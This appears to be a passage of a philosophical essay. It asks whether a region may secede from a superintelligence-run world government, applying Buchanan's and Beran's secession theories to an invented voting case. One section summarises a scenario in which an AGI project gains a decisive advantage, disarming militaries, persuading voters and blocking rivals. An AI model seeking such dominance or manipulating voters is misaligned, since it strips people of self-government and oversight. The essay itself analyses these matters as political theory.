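# May a region withdraw from a global authority that a world majority approved?

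## What it means for a region to withdraw from a global authority

A group secedes when it withdraws from a political authority along with the territory it lives on. Norway seceded from Sweden in 1905 and the Baltic republics from the Soviet Union in 1991, and parties in Quebec have campaigned for decades to take the province out of Canada. Philosophers largely neglected secession until late in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* suggests two reasons why they took it up. Attempts became more common, and more of them succeeded, as small states had less reason to fear conquest and could trade more freely. Over roughly the same years, more people came to accept that minorities inside a state may have a claim to govern themselves, which raises the question of whether some of them may leave.

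Allen Buchanan, Harry Beran and Christopher Wellman each developed an account of when a group may withdraw from an ordinary state. If Quebec left Canada, there would still be nearly two hundred other countries. The question changes if a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field) runs a single world government that most of the world's voters approved but one region's voters did not. Any verdict on that region's claim is an inference that extends the three accounts beyond the cases they were built for.

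### Leaving with the land

Tomasi's *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, a review of Buchanan's book *Secession* (1991), sets out how the book distinguishes secession from emigration and revolution. An emigrant leaves, and the government keeps both the land and its authority over everyone who stays. She disputes only its power to control exit. A revolutionary wants to overthrow the government or remake it for everybody. A secessionist can accept that the government rightly rules other people elsewhere, but she denies that it may rule her group in the territory where the group lives, and she tries to end that rule by moving the border.

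A personal exemption changes even less. A conscientious objector who refuses military service stays in the country, obeys its other laws and leaves its borders unchanged. Someone could also demand total independence for himself and his land. Buchanan calls such a person an "individual independent" and keeps "secessionist" for groups. In his view, nobody can describe the act of seceding together without mentioning the group, so the right to do it cannot be a bundle of individual rights. Tomasi is unconvinced. He points out that nobody can describe a marriage without mentioning a couple either, yet individual rights to choose a spouse are enough for people to marry. On his view, each person could hold a right to secede, and a group could decide to use those rights at the same time. He doubts that a patchwork of tiny countries would follow, since leaving is burdensome and cooperation has benefits.

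Secession is harder to justify than emigration because it involves a claim to land. A group with an excellent complaint against its government must still explain why it should get the territory too.

### What kind of right

A secession is consensual if the state losing territory agrees to it or a constitutional procedure allows it, as when Norway and Sweden negotiated their separation. Otherwise it is unilateral, as when Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971 and won its independence in a war. Philosophers concentrate on unilateral secession, which is more common, more contested and more violent.

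"A right to secede" can also mean either a permission or what philosophers call a claim-right. Two people who notice the same coin on the pavement each have permission to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. A lender whose loan has fallen due has a claim-right, because the borrower has a duty to pay. If a region has only a permission to secede, its people do nothing wrong by declaring independence, and the government may do nothing wrong by stopping them. If it has a claim-right, the government and everyone else must refrain from interfering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that writers on secession rarely make this distinction, so when they test a theory on an imagined case, it is often unclear which kind of right the reader's intuition supports.

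For a region under a superintelligent government, the practical question depends mostly on whether the region merely has permission to withdraw or the government also has a duty not to stop it. Permission alone has some value to people who can defend their withdrawal, but very little to people who have no chance of doing so.

Even a claim-right can be outweighed, just as a promise to meet a friend for lunch is outweighed when the person who made it passes a road accident and can help. Philosophers call such a right "pro tanto" or, more plainly, "defeasible". A right to secede is plausible only in this form, since an absolute one would oblige everybody to let a region go whatever the consequences. A region with good grounds for leaving might lose its claim if its departure would set off a serious war. But a defeasible right still shifts the burden of argument to those who would hold the region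 back, who have to name the consideration that defeats it.

### Where the theories divide

The main disagreement is over whether a group must suffer a wrong before it may secede. Remedial theorists, of whom Buchanan is the leading example, think it must. They model secession on the right of revolution, which a people acquires only when a government violates more basic rights, and they allow unilateral secession only as a last resort against persistent and serious injustice. Choice theorists, also called plebiscitary theorists, agree that injustice can justify leaving but deny that it is necessary. They think the majority in a territory may leave because it wants to, provided it can set up a government that does what a legitimate government must do. Beran derives this from the voluntary character of political membership, and Wellman from the group's ability to perform the tasks that justify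 political authority. Another school gives the right to nations as such, so the dispute becomes one about who counts as a nation. Theorists who ground the right differently sometimes agree on the conditions that defeat it, and then they may give the same answer about a particular region for different reasons.

### How a global authority could arise

No world government exists, and accounts of how one might form are speculative. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how one could develop from the first project to build AGI, an AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work.

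If the project also manages to make its AGI do what it is meant to do, somebody must decide whose wishes the AGI follows. The obvious arrangement gives the final say to the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and whatever it goes on to build. If the AGI speeds up AI research enough, superintelligence arrives soon afterwards, and the project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. For example, Forethought says the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence or claiming resources in space. The project could still hand power back, but only if it chose to.

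How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast improvement lasts, how far one project can manage without outside suppliers, and who runs that project. A company is the least likely candidate, because its government can watch it and seize it. A single government is harder to check, although other countries could threaten war or withhold the parts needed for making chips. A consortium of governments might include the whole chip supply chain and have fewer rivals left to threaten it. Forethought also lists outcomes in which progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. It claims only that nobody can rule out the dramatic outcome on present evidence, which is probably as strong a claim as that evidence supports.

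Nobody in this scenario asks the world's voters. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power, and partly because of a survey in 24 countries. In that survey, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, against 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The note also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion gains only about one more. That may be a fair way to count how many moral outlooks are represented, but it doesn't show whether a given region agreed to anything, which a secessionist will ask about.

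The note says that countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. Otherwise, they might steal the AI model or launch strikes to prevent a world government. Some countries would therefore remain outside such a coalition, at least on paper.

### Handing over by choice

People might also put an AI in charge deliberately. Scott Alexander defends the idea in *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2026). He distinguishes two positions that critics tend to confuse. "Successionists", whom he opposes, want AIs to replace humans as rulers of the Earth regardless of human interests. "Handoverists" put human interests first and think that AIs in control may serve those interests best if the AIs reliably share human aims. His argument rests on a liberal view of the state as a service provider. If machines can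 provide public order and coordination better than politicians do, he sees no more reason to keep the politicians than to keep human refuse collectors.

Alexander offers five proposals, from weakest to strongest. The first, "Kemalist AI", starts from the idea that AI could replace the workers and soldiers whose cooperation a would-be tyrant now needs. He therefore wants military AIs with a built-in loyalty to democracy itself instead of to any president or committee. In "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, a constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for election. In "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on their political views, and the AIs negotiate and vote on everyone's behalf. The fourth is "Night Watchman" (Parekh 2026, *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*). The fifth, "God", is that once people have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is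 fully aligned with them, they should ask it to arrange the world as it thinks best (quoted in Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*).

The first two proposals have no provision for leaving. Alexander frames them around the United States, so a citizen who disliked the result could still emigrate. The parliament lets a citizen override his AI representative and vote in person, but presumably he is still bound by the result if he loses. Under the fifth proposal, a region could leave only if the AI thought it should.

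Two of Alexander's own ideas are in tension with denying regions an exit. His picture of the state as a service provider, taken seriously, gives some support to a right to leave, because a customer who dislikes a provider can normally change to another. An army loyal to democracy has no clear instructions when a region votes to secede, because there are then two majorities, one in the whole and one in the region, and majority rule does not determine which one the army should follow.

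Others reject the handover itself. Teslo finds it hard to see where the consent of most of humanity comes in. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) writes "I do not consent" and argues that any permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to refuse it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls handing governance to AI a terrible idea. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, prints his statement in full. Amodei argues that even if autocracy did decide faster and better, as its defenders have long claimed, that would not justify giving up self-determination, and he thinks the same is true of rule by AI. Mowshowitz replies, in effect, that the critics have no stable plan other than not building superintelligence.

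A worldwide vote would at least partly answer Teslo's objection. It would not answer Zhou's, because if the losing voters live in one region, they may ask to withdraw.

### How this authority differs from a state

Four differences matter for the theories. They come from comparing the two kinds of government and not from the literature on secession.

People often tell a discontented citizen of an ordinary state that she is free to leave. Under a global authority, she could move anywhere on Earth and still live under the same government. If the authority also controlled access to space, as Forethought imagines, even leaving the planet would not help, and secession would be the only form of exit left.

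The first region to withdraw from a global authority would have no other states to recognise it, so it could seek recognition only from the authority itself. Bangladesh, by contrast, had the support of India's army in 1971 and could appeal to other governments afterwards. The region also could not join a friendly neighbour, as some secessionists aim to do. It would always be surrounded by territory still under the authority. Buchanan calls this "hole-of-the-donut" secession and treats it as the less common type.

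The ruler is more capable than any rival. Much of the worry about unilateral secession is about war, and a ruler that can disarm a region without bloodshed may have no war to fear. But the prospect of a costly war is also one reason governments negotiate, and that pressure would be gone. Forethought includes persuasion among the tools a superintelligent project could use against its competitors. If the project could also use persuasion on voters, a referendum in the region would be weaker evidence of what people there want, whichever way it went.

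Finally, the region may never have agreed to join. This is the least distinctive of the four, since many regions in existing states never agreed either, and some were conquered. But where the authority began with a ballot, there is a public record of how the region voted, which is unusual.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, four billion people vote on whether to establish a global authority, and 62% approve. Region R has 40 million inhabitants, of whom 25 million are eligible voters. Most of those who vote there reject the authority, but voters in its coastal district, D, approve it by a wide margin. Ten years later, R holds a vote on leaving.

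| Vote | Ballots cast | For the authority | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding vote, world | 4 billion | 62% (2.48 billion) | 38% (1.52 billion) |
| Founding vote, region R | 20 million | 32% (6.4 million) | 68% (13.6 million) |
| Founding vote, district D (part of R) | 2 million | 70% (1.4 million) | 30% (0.6 million) |
| Vote on leaving, region R | 20 million | 40% to stay (8 million) | 60% to leave (12 million) |
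| Vote on leaving, district D | not specified | 65% to stay | 35% to leave |

R cast half of one per cent of the ballots in the founding vote, too few to change the result however its people voted. Without them, the authority would still have won with just over 62%. Outside D, 13 million of 18 million voters, or 72%, voted no, a higher share than in the region as a whole.

The vote on leaving is less clear-cut. Twelve million is a comfortable majority of those who voted but, if the register still stands at 25 million, only 48% of those entitled to vote. The margin is smaller than it was at the founding, though the two ballots asked different questions. Someone who opposed the authority at the start may have got used to it or may fear the consequences of leaving.

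R also pays 60 billion dollars a year more into the global fund than it gets back. That is 1,500 dollars per inhabitant and 2% of the 3 trillion dollar fund. These figures do not show whether the authority has treated R badly in those ten years, and for a remedial theorist, whether R may withdraw depends almost entirely on that.

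## Has the region been wronged? Buchanan's remedial theory

Allen Buchanan developed his theory in the book *Secession* (1991), the article "Theories of Secession" (1997) and the book *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). He always required serious injustice but changed his list of injustices, so R's prospects depend partly on which list a judge uses.

### The wrongs that count

The least controversial ground for leaving is large-scale violation of basic human rights. If a government kills members of a group or persistently violates their basic rights, and nothing short of leaving will stop it, the group may leave and take the land it lives on. Buchanan's 1991 example, as Tomasi describes it in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, is a group of Polish Jews who fought between 1941 and 1945 to hold a sanctuary in part of German-occupied Poland.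 They had no earlier title to that land as a group, but Buchanan thinks the need to escape extermination gave them one.

A region that was unjustly annexed already had title to its territory. The Baltic republics were independent until the Soviet Union absorbed them, so in 1991 they were taking back their own territory. Buchanan calls this "the reappropriation, by the legitimate owner, of stolen property". He extends the point to land that a state inherited from an earlier wrongdoer, as Pakistan inherited Bangladesh from a British Empire that had conquered it. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer thinks only a claim of this kind can justify secession. Buchanan disagrees because her rule would have denied the Polish Jews their sanctuary.

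In 2004 Buchanan added the persistent breach of autonomy agreements to his grounds for secession. A minority has this ground if its government grants it some self-government and then keeps violating the arrangement, or revokes it, as Slobodan Milošević did in Kosovo in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan was considering in 2021 whether a government's refusal even to negotiate about autonomy with a group that has a reasonable claim to it should also count.

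The encyclopedia's list of Buchanan's grounds for secession omits two arguments from his 1991 book. The first is about economic exploitation. Sanjaume, in *Liberal Democracy and Secession*, counts unjust redistribution away from a region among Buchanan's original grounds. The second would let a group secede to save its culture, under five conditions. The culture must really be in danger, milder protections must be inadequate, the culture must meet minimum standards of justice, the new state must respect individual rights and let people leave, and neither the existing state nor anyone else may have a valid claim to the territory. A government that has treated its people justly will normally have such a claim, so the cultural argument rarely justifies secession by a region with no other complaint.

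### Why a just government keeps its land

Buchanan needs an account of what entitles governments to control territory, because a government's crimes against a group don't by themselves show that the group should get part of the country. The crimes might show only that some officials should go to prison.

Buchanan starts by presuming that states recognized as legitimate under international law have valid claims to their land. Such a claim depends on the state doing its job, which is to provide justice to the people who live there. If the state persistently commits grave injustices against a group, and the group can secure its basic rights only by leaving, the state loses its claim to that part of the land, and the group may set up a government there that will provide justice. A state that does its job keeps its land, even if a local majority wants to leave. According to *Institutional Morality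 and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, a paper on Buchanan's method, that job is to adequately protect human rights, democracy and justice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this account with explaining how a state can lose land it once rightly held, and with giving governments a reason to act justly, since only unjust ones risk losing territory.

The account could count against R, because a superintelligence that reliably pursued human interests might protect people's rights better than any human government has. If good government gives a title to territory, the global authority would have a better title to the Earth than any existing state has to its own land.

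The political theorist Charles Beitz ran into a version of this problem over colonialism. *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession* (Weltman 2018) recounts that Beitz objected to colonial rule because of its distributive injustice, not because it denied people self-determination. That committed him to the view that the most benevolent possible empire does nothing wrong and should resist if its subjects try to become independent. Beitz admitted that this seems implausible. Buchanan can avoid some of this difficulty because he counts unjust annexation as a wrong in itself. But if a region joined the authority properly, was governed well and later changed its mind, he would have to say that it must stay.

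### The four tests

In the 1997 article, Buchanan asked what would happen if lawmakers adopted a given theory of secession. He proposed four tests, which Weltman quotes and rejects.

The first criterion is "minimal realism", which requires that adopting the theory would serve basic values better than the status quo does, and that the theory has a significant prospect of becoming law through the processes by which states actually make international law. Second, the theory must build on the morally better principles of existing international law, or at least not squarely contradict them. Third, its adoption must not create perverse incentives. Fourth, it must be "morally accessible", meaning that its justification appeals to people across different cultures.

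Buchanan thinks choice theories are unrealistic, conflict with international law and create bad incentives. States make international law, and they are unlikely to adopt a rule that lets local majorities break them up. He thinks their reasons go beyond selfishness, since secure borders protect people's safety, rights and expectations, and citizens have more reason to take part in politics if they know their decisions will still bind their children. He therefore wants to keep the legal principle that protects the territory of legitimate states, which a majority's right to leave contradicts. Such a right would also give governments an incentive to withhold resources and autonomy from minorities to keep them from becoming capable of running a state. On moral accessibility, he thinks no theory clearly fails, though his own fits common intuitions best.

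Critics have attacked the tests themselves. Kai Nielsen regards minimal realism as realpolitik with no moral weight. Margaret Moore points out that the rights of slaves and women once had no realistic prospect of becoming law either. Buchanan may have come to agree, since the five criteria that *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination* lists from his 2004 book include a cogent theory of territorial claims but not minimal realism.

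Others use the incentive test against Buchanan. Weltman says that if only mistreated minorities who live close together may leave, a government could scatter its minorities, hide its abuses or keep those abuses just below the threshold that would justify leaving. Sanjaume warns that separatists who need an atrocity to justify independence will have a reason to provoke one. Nobody has good evidence about which of these incentives would matter most, so it's hard to see how the test could favour Buchanan as clearly as he thinks.

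Buchanan wrote these tests for a world of many states, so applying them to a world with one state requires inference.

Minimal realism, the test of whether a proposed rule could realistically become law, works badly under a global authority. There are no separate states to make treaties, so a rule becomes law only if the authority accepts it. A theory of secession would then fail the test whenever the authority it would restrain opposes it. The test makes sense only before the founding, when drafters and voters can still write an exit rule into the charter.

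The test of fit with international law still partly applies. Rules that protect borders against other states would have no use, but human-rights law could become part of the authority's constitution, and a theory of secession should still fit it. Buchanan's point about binding one's children also applies. Weltman suggests a less drastic way to meet it, by making a departing region keep some of the old laws in force. He adds that a world state able to protect human rights, perhaps including a right to secede, might do better than the present system.

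Incentives matter more under a global authority because no foreign powers could help an abused region leave, so Buchanan's rule would restrain the ruler only if someone inside the order could enforce it. A superintelligence that sincerely pursued justice wouldn't need the restraint, but one that took instructions from a governing board would be only as just as the board. The board would also have a loophole in Buchanan's 2004 list of grounds for secession, because a government that never signs an autonomy agreement can never breach one. Adding refusal to negotiate, a ground he considered in 2021, would close the loophole.

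Moral accessibility applies fully to a global authority. It may be more demanding there, because people who reject the justification for a worldwide rule cannot move somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

### What the authority has done since the founding

Suppose a benevolent AI runs the authority. It persecutes nobody in R, the courts are fair, and local newspapers campaign for independence without interference. R then has no human-rights ground for withdrawing. Under the strictest remedial theories, which recognise no other ground, R must stay.

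Buchanan's own theory gives R a slightly stronger case, because he includes democracy among the things that a state must protect. If the world's voters can still replace the AI, the authority meets this requirement. If they gave up that power for good, as they would under Scott Alexander's "God" proposal, the authority's title looks weaker everywhere. But every other region would have the same complaint, and the obvious remedy is to restore elections for everybody. R could appeal to secession as a last resort only after that remedy had failed.

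R's net payment of 60 billion dollars a year into the global fund does not by itself show exploitation, because any tax system that takes more from the rich has net contributors, and R may simply have high incomes. R's government would have to show that the authority charges R more than equally wealthy regions, or spends less on R than on regions with the same needs. Even then, it would have to ask for a fairer formula before withdrawing. It would also be relying on a ground, exploitation, that Buchanan's later list omits.

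The authority also hasn't breached an autonomy agreement, because the founders in the invented case never made one. If they had won over doubtful regions, including R, by promising them control of their schools, police and land use, and the AI had repeatedly overridden local laws on those subjects because its own were better, R would have a ground for withdrawing. The AI's good intentions would not justify the breach, because R's people had bargained for the power to make their own decisions, including worse ones. I expect a benevolent superintelligence would be more prone to this wrong than to any other on Buchanan's list.

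In *Secession as a Remedial Right*, Michel Seymour (2007) accepts that nations may secede unilaterally only to remedy an injustice. But he also thinks every nation has a right to "internal self-determination", which means developing its own economy, society and culture and settling its political status within the larger state. He would add the denial of this right to Buchanan's list of injustices, even where the state had made no prior agreement with the region.

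Seymour defends the addition by judging Buchanan's theory by Buchanan's own tests. He reads the United Nations' 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations as allowing secession where a state systematically violates human rights, represents a people unfairly or denies it internal self-determination, so Buchanan's list is shorter than the one already in international law. He also finds the theory unrealistic because it offers the right to any cultural group, while the United Nations has assisted nations such as Eritrea and East Timor but never a religious or linguistic group as such. He warns that peoples who find the list unfairly short may turn to violence, and he doubts that a theory focused on individual rights and rooted in Western liberalism will persuade the rest of the world.

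His reading of the law is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, international law recognises a right to unilateral secession only for peoples under colonial domination, although several documents refer more broadly to the self-determination of all peoples. In *Remedial Secession*, Van den Driest treats how far, if at all, a right to secede from serious injustice has become law as an open question.

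A remedial theorist can also reply that Seymour conflates two questions. She can favour generous autonomy for minorities and still deny that a minority without it may leave, so that disputes over local powers don't become disputes over borders. That is a good reply as long as somebody can make the state grant autonomy. Where nobody can, the minority has a right it cannot enforce, and Buchanan's 2021 candidate looks closer to Seymour's view. Seymour would still protect only nations, though against any denial of self-government, while Buchanan would protect any group with a reasonable claim, but only against a refusal to negotiate.

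Seymour's answer therefore depends on whether the people of R are a nation. If they are, and the authority runs everything from the centre, R has a ground for leaving even if the authority rules kindly. If R is just a prosperous part of some larger country, his argument gives it no such ground. Buchanan's candidate ground applies only if R's government has asked for autonomy and the authority has refused to discuss it. In the invented case, R went straight from the founding to a vote on leaving, and its leaders would have done better to ask for autonomy first.

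R's people might also complain that they will always lose, because they cast only half of one per cent of the ballots. Political theorists call a group a "permanent minority" if the political process will persistently override its most basic values. Losers in a democracy can usually hope to win next time, but such a group cannot. Anna Stilz, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this alienation deserves an institutional response if the minority's aims are compatible with basic justice. She expects this to mean greater autonomy in most cases, because without some injustice the minority's claim rarely outweighs the value of stability and the risk of violence.

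R may not be such a minority. About 1.5 billion people elsewhere also voted against the authority, and R's voters could probably find allies on most questions. They may be permanently outnumbered only on whether the authority should exist.

### Did the founding vote annex the region?

R has a better case if it appeals to how the authority was founded. Buchanan's annexation ground protects the territory of a legitimate state, so it matters what R was before the vote. If R was a province of a larger country whose government properly joined the new order, nobody took territory from R, because the larger country had the right to commit the land. R's case is stronger if it was a legitimate independent state whose government never agreed to accept the result of a worldwide vote.

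The founding was arguably an annexation. If France and Belgium held a joint vote on merging, French voters could approve the merger without a single Belgian vote. If France then took over Belgium on that basis, most people would call it annexation, even if the majority was large and the count was fair. R was in Belgium's position, with the rest of the world in place of France.

Weltman distinguishes annexation, in which a state takes another's territory on its own initiative, from "accession", in which the territory's residents ask to join. R's voters asked for the opposite by more than two to one. Ten years of good government don't invalidate the complaint, just as a thief's good care of stolen property doesn't remove the owner's right to reclaim it.

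One argument on the other side is that an annexing state grows at its neighbour's expense and rules over the people it has taken in. When the global authority was founded, every state gave up its sovereignty, and R's citizens got the same vote as everyone else. These differences remove much of what makes conquest objectionable, but the Belgians would have had equal votes in the merged country too, and their country would still have disappeared against their will.

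A better argument uses Buchanan's own premise that states are entitled to their territory because they provide justice. Suppose that before the founding, several governments were racing to build a superintelligence that none of them could control, and no ordinary state could protect its citizens from the result. R's government could then no longer do what justified its claim to the land, so that claim was already failing when the authority replaced it.

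This argument would justify ruling R only if R's government could not protect its people and ruling R was necessary to protect them. If the authority could have controlled the dangerous technology and left R to govern itself in everything else, the argument would justify only control of the technology.

Another argument is legal. Buchanan holds that a legitimate state is one with a certain status under the institutions of international law. If those institutions changed, R might have lost its statehood without anyone seizing something that still belonged to it. But states ordinarily have to accept a treaty before it binds them, so a change that R's government rejected would have broken the rules in force at the time.

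On these assumptions, I think R's people can rightly complain that they were annexed, unless the founders had to rule them to protect them. (Whether a world majority could acquire authority over R in some other way is a separate question.) The remedy would be to restore the old state within its old borders, including district D, where 70% of voters had approved the authority.

### Ten years or two generations

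A complaint about annexation can't last forever. So many borders result from conquest that, without a time limit, nearly every state would face claims from people whose ancestors lost a war. But if the limit is short, a conqueror need only wait for it to expire. Buchanan called this the problem of a "moral statute of limitations" in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the questions that remedial theorists must still answer.

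The Baltic republics, which Buchanan treats as a model of justified secession, left the Soviet Union in 1991, 51 years after it annexed them. Ten years is short by that rough benchmark. Most of the adults who voted against the authority in R are still alive, and many former officials could go back to work in a restored government. Opposition has fallen since the founding, which is evidence of what people want now but doesn't change what happened at the founding.

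Sixty years after the founding, somebody who was 18 at the time would be 78. Most of the people who lost their state would be dead, and most of R's inhabitants would have lived only under the authority. Families would have moved in from elsewhere, reasonably believing they were moving within one country.

*Initial Citizenship and Rectificatory Secession* identifies a moral dilemma about who should be the first citizens of a state that secedes to correct an old injustice. In other secessions, all legal residents can expect to keep the equal citizenship they had. If a restored state admitted only the old citizens and their descendants, it would exclude people who have done nothing wrong. If it admitted everyone, people who came to R only because of the annexation would help decide its future.

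On Buchanan's account, time also strengthens the authority's position, because sixty years of just government earns a claim to territory. But there are reasons to give time less weight here than in an ordinary case. The authority may oversee R's schools and could be extraordinarily persuasive, so it might itself have produced the next generation's acceptance. A fixed time limit would also reward the authority for stalling.

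Filing a lawsuit often stops the limitation period from running, and a similar rule would be sensible for annexed regions. If R's people kept pressing their claim through votes and petitions, it would keep most of its force, and the vote in the tenth year would count as filing suit. If they dropped the claim for two generations, restoring the old state would be hard to justify, and R might be left with a claim to some autonomy within the order.

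### The missing theory of territory

All of this assumes that the land belonged to R's people in a way that good government by somebody else cannot replace. It isn't clear that a remedial theorist can say so. Amandine Catala argues that remedial theories give an inadequate, arbitrary and internally inconsistent account of when a group has a valid claim to territory. In her view, remedial theorists already rely on a broader idea of justice than the one they state, and if they admitted this, they would have to accept many more claims to territory and so many more secessions.

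Before the founding, R's own government provided justice in R, and now the authority does. If title to land comes only from providing justice, this supports both claims equally and cannot show that the land should go back to R. A remedial theorist who thinks it should needs a further reason why the land belongs to R's people in particular, such as that they lived there and governed themselves together.

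Catala's own account, in *Secession and Annexation* (2015), is of this kind. She bases claims to territory on occupancy and peoplehood, and argues that the reasons for condemning annexation also support secession.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that, without an account of what entitles a state to its territory, Buchanan's remedial theory would arbitrarily favour the status quo by placing the burden of proof on secessionists. But it says a justice-based theory of legitimacy could provide that account, and it cites later work in which Buchanan develops such a theory.

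The encyclopedia also argues that choice theorists face a harder problem than Buchanan does. They have to explain why people living in one part of a country may take it out of the country by majority vote, when the territory belongs to the country's people as a whole. *On the Morality of Secession* (2022) defends Buchanan similarly, arguing that theories which don't require an injustice cannot overcome the state's right to its territory. This is a fair point against his rivals, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in his own theory.

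A more direct reply would be that annexing a just state is wrong because it overrides institutions that already work, whatever replaces them. That explains why the founders wronged R at the time, but not why R should get its state back now, since the authority's institutions also work and the same principle protects them.

To judge R's claim, a remedial theorist therefore has to decide what gives anyone a right to land. If only justice does, R's annexation claim lapses once the authority has governed it well for a while, and ten years may be long enough. If a people has some claim to the place where it lives and governs itself, R's claim survives, but so might the claims of regions that nobody ever annexed.

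## Did the region consent? Beran's theory

Harry Beran accepts that a region may have a claim to leave even if nobody ever annexed it. In his view, a government is entitled to rule a territory only if the people there belong to it willingly, however good its record. "A Liberal Theory of Secession" (1984) makes this case, and Beran kept revising it until the late 1990s. The group that leaves only has to live together in one place and want to go, without having to be a nation or share a culture.

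Under Beran's theory, the authority's ten years of decent government matter less in R's case, and how R's people voted matters much more.

### From the person to the border

Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, traces the reasoning of Beran's 1984 article. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every person is a self-governing chooser, with authority over his or her own life.
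2. Only a person's own consent can make her a member of an association, and a state is an association. It has no enforceable moral claims on people except those they have freely accepted.
3. Political unity must therefore be voluntary, and the only just borders are those that reflect people's willingness to live together.
4. So if most members of a territorially concentrated group want to leave a state, the state should let them, wherever this is morally and practically possible.

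Beran also argues from majority rule. A majority may outvote a minority on taxes because both already belong to the same political unit, but it can't settle whether they belong to the same unit by outvoting the minority. If that is right, the 62% who approved the global authority could decide for themselves but not for R.

In 1998 Beran added an argument about agency, which Mavri sets out and criticises in *Rethinking the Right to Secession* (2012). On this argument, a liberal state acts for the people as an agent acts for a client, so it gets all its rights from them and they can dismiss it. If a substantial part of the population no longer wants the state to act for it, it may end the relationship and take its territory with it.

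This describes a government by superintelligence quite well, since people who defend handing power to an AI often describe it as a better provider of services. It is weaker as an argument for taking territory. Someone who shares a lawyer with her brothers can stop using him, but this doesn't entitle her to a third of the family house.

### Does every obligation need consent?

Beran's starting point is less secure than he supposes. Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, objects that Beran treats individual self-determination as the foundation of every liberal theory. Many liberals start from the protection of individual rights, and they think a government that protects those rights is legitimate whether or not anyone chose it. A global authority would also govern many people who aren't liberals.

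Webb objects that people have duties they never accepted. Parents can't end their obligations to a child by withdrawing consent, and a doctor must consider a patient's interests because the patient is vulnerable, whatever the doctor agreed to. Beran could reply that these duties don't make anyone a member of anything. That seems right, but R would still have some obligations to the rest of the world that no vote can remove, such as a duty not to build a technology that might kill people elsewhere. R's refusal might therefore release it from the authority's taxes and school curriculum, but not from every rule the authority enforces.

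Mavri thinks the theory fails because citizens almost never give explicit consent to their states, and tacit consent is too doubtful to replace it. People who believe in tacit consent usually say that a citizen who stays when they could leave has accepted the government. Under a global authority nobody can leave, so staying doesn't show consent. The authority does have explicit consent from 2.48 billion people, probably more than any government in history has had, and 6.4 million of them live in R. But it also has a written record of 13.6 million refusals there.

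### How a majority takes its dissenters along

In R's later vote, 12 million people chose to leave and 8 million to stay. If R goes, the 8 million lose a membership they want and get one they haven't consented to. Beran argues from premises about each person's consent to a conclusion about a majority's.

Graíño Ferrer and Kühn's main objection to Beran, in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, is that he bases the right to secede on the individual but lets only a territorial group exercise it. He compares political ties to marriage and employment, yet people don't choose their neighbours as they choose a spouse. They mostly live where they grew up, and their political association follows from that. So it isn't obvious that a majority of one's neighbours has the authority to consent on one's behalf.

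Beran's best answer is that, since people can't each have their own state, we should maximize the number who live in "mutually desired political association". He thinks repeated majority votes in ever smaller areas will do this. If R stays, 12 million voters will be under a government they don't want, compared with 8 million if R leaves. Leaving is therefore better by this measure, and letting district D stay with the authority would improve the result further.

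This is a sensible way to draw borders, but it's a different argument from the one Beran started with. The aim is now to have as few unwilling members as possible, so nobody's consent is decisive. Someone who accepts that aim might want to count other things too, such as how strongly the losers object.

*A defense of the moral and legal right to secede* (Vaca and Artiga, 2021) reports and answers an objection from the political theorist Alan Patten. Patten divides a region's people into those who identify with the region, with the larger state, or with both. He argues that a state that properly recognizes the region gives everyone some of what they want, while independence gives the majority everything and the minority nothing. Vaca and Artiga reply with the example of a region where 90% identify with the region and want to secede, 5% identify with the larger state, and 5% identify with both.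 It's hard to believe that the 10% should prevail. But R's vote split 60 to 40, and Patten's argument is much stronger at that ratio.

Vaca and Artiga add that every democratic decision leaves some people outvoted, so secession is no worse than a tax bill in this respect. This argument is less convincing, because people who lose a vote on tax can try again at the next election, while R's 8 million would have to persuade both their neighbours and the authority to reunite.

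The same arithmetic does not justify the founding vote, even though the vote gave 2.48 billion people the government they wanted and imposed it on only 1.52 billion. Because Beran specifies "mutually", his freedom of association covers only willing partners, and R was unwilling. The authority's supporters had a right to unite with each other but not to include R.

Another question is which group should vote. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked that the people can't decide until someone decides who the people are. Beran believes repeated voting solves this problem because it always produces a definite result. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn reply that every ballot, however small, needs a boundary that somebody drew beforehand. R has a boundary only because some earlier government marked it on a map.

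Beran holds that the smallest group that may secede is a "territorial community", which has a common habitat, contains many families and can sustain itself over time. Angell and Huseby argue in *Secession and Political Capacity* that plebiscitary theories often can't distinguish groups from individuals, so even one person might have a right to secede. Beran's limit excludes a single householder, but the reason can't be that her consent matters less than a village's.

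Beran's account of land is the least developed part of his theory. He says that people who have a right to the property they occupy may change who is sovereign over it. According to Freeman, Beran supports that right by appealing at various points to a traditional homeland, a community's need for its land, just acquisition, and everyone's right to a fair share of the habitable Earth, without connecting these ideas to each other or to consent. R's people could appeal to their homeland and to just acquisition, but the idea of fair shares might count against them if R has a lot of land and few people.

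### When Beran would refuse

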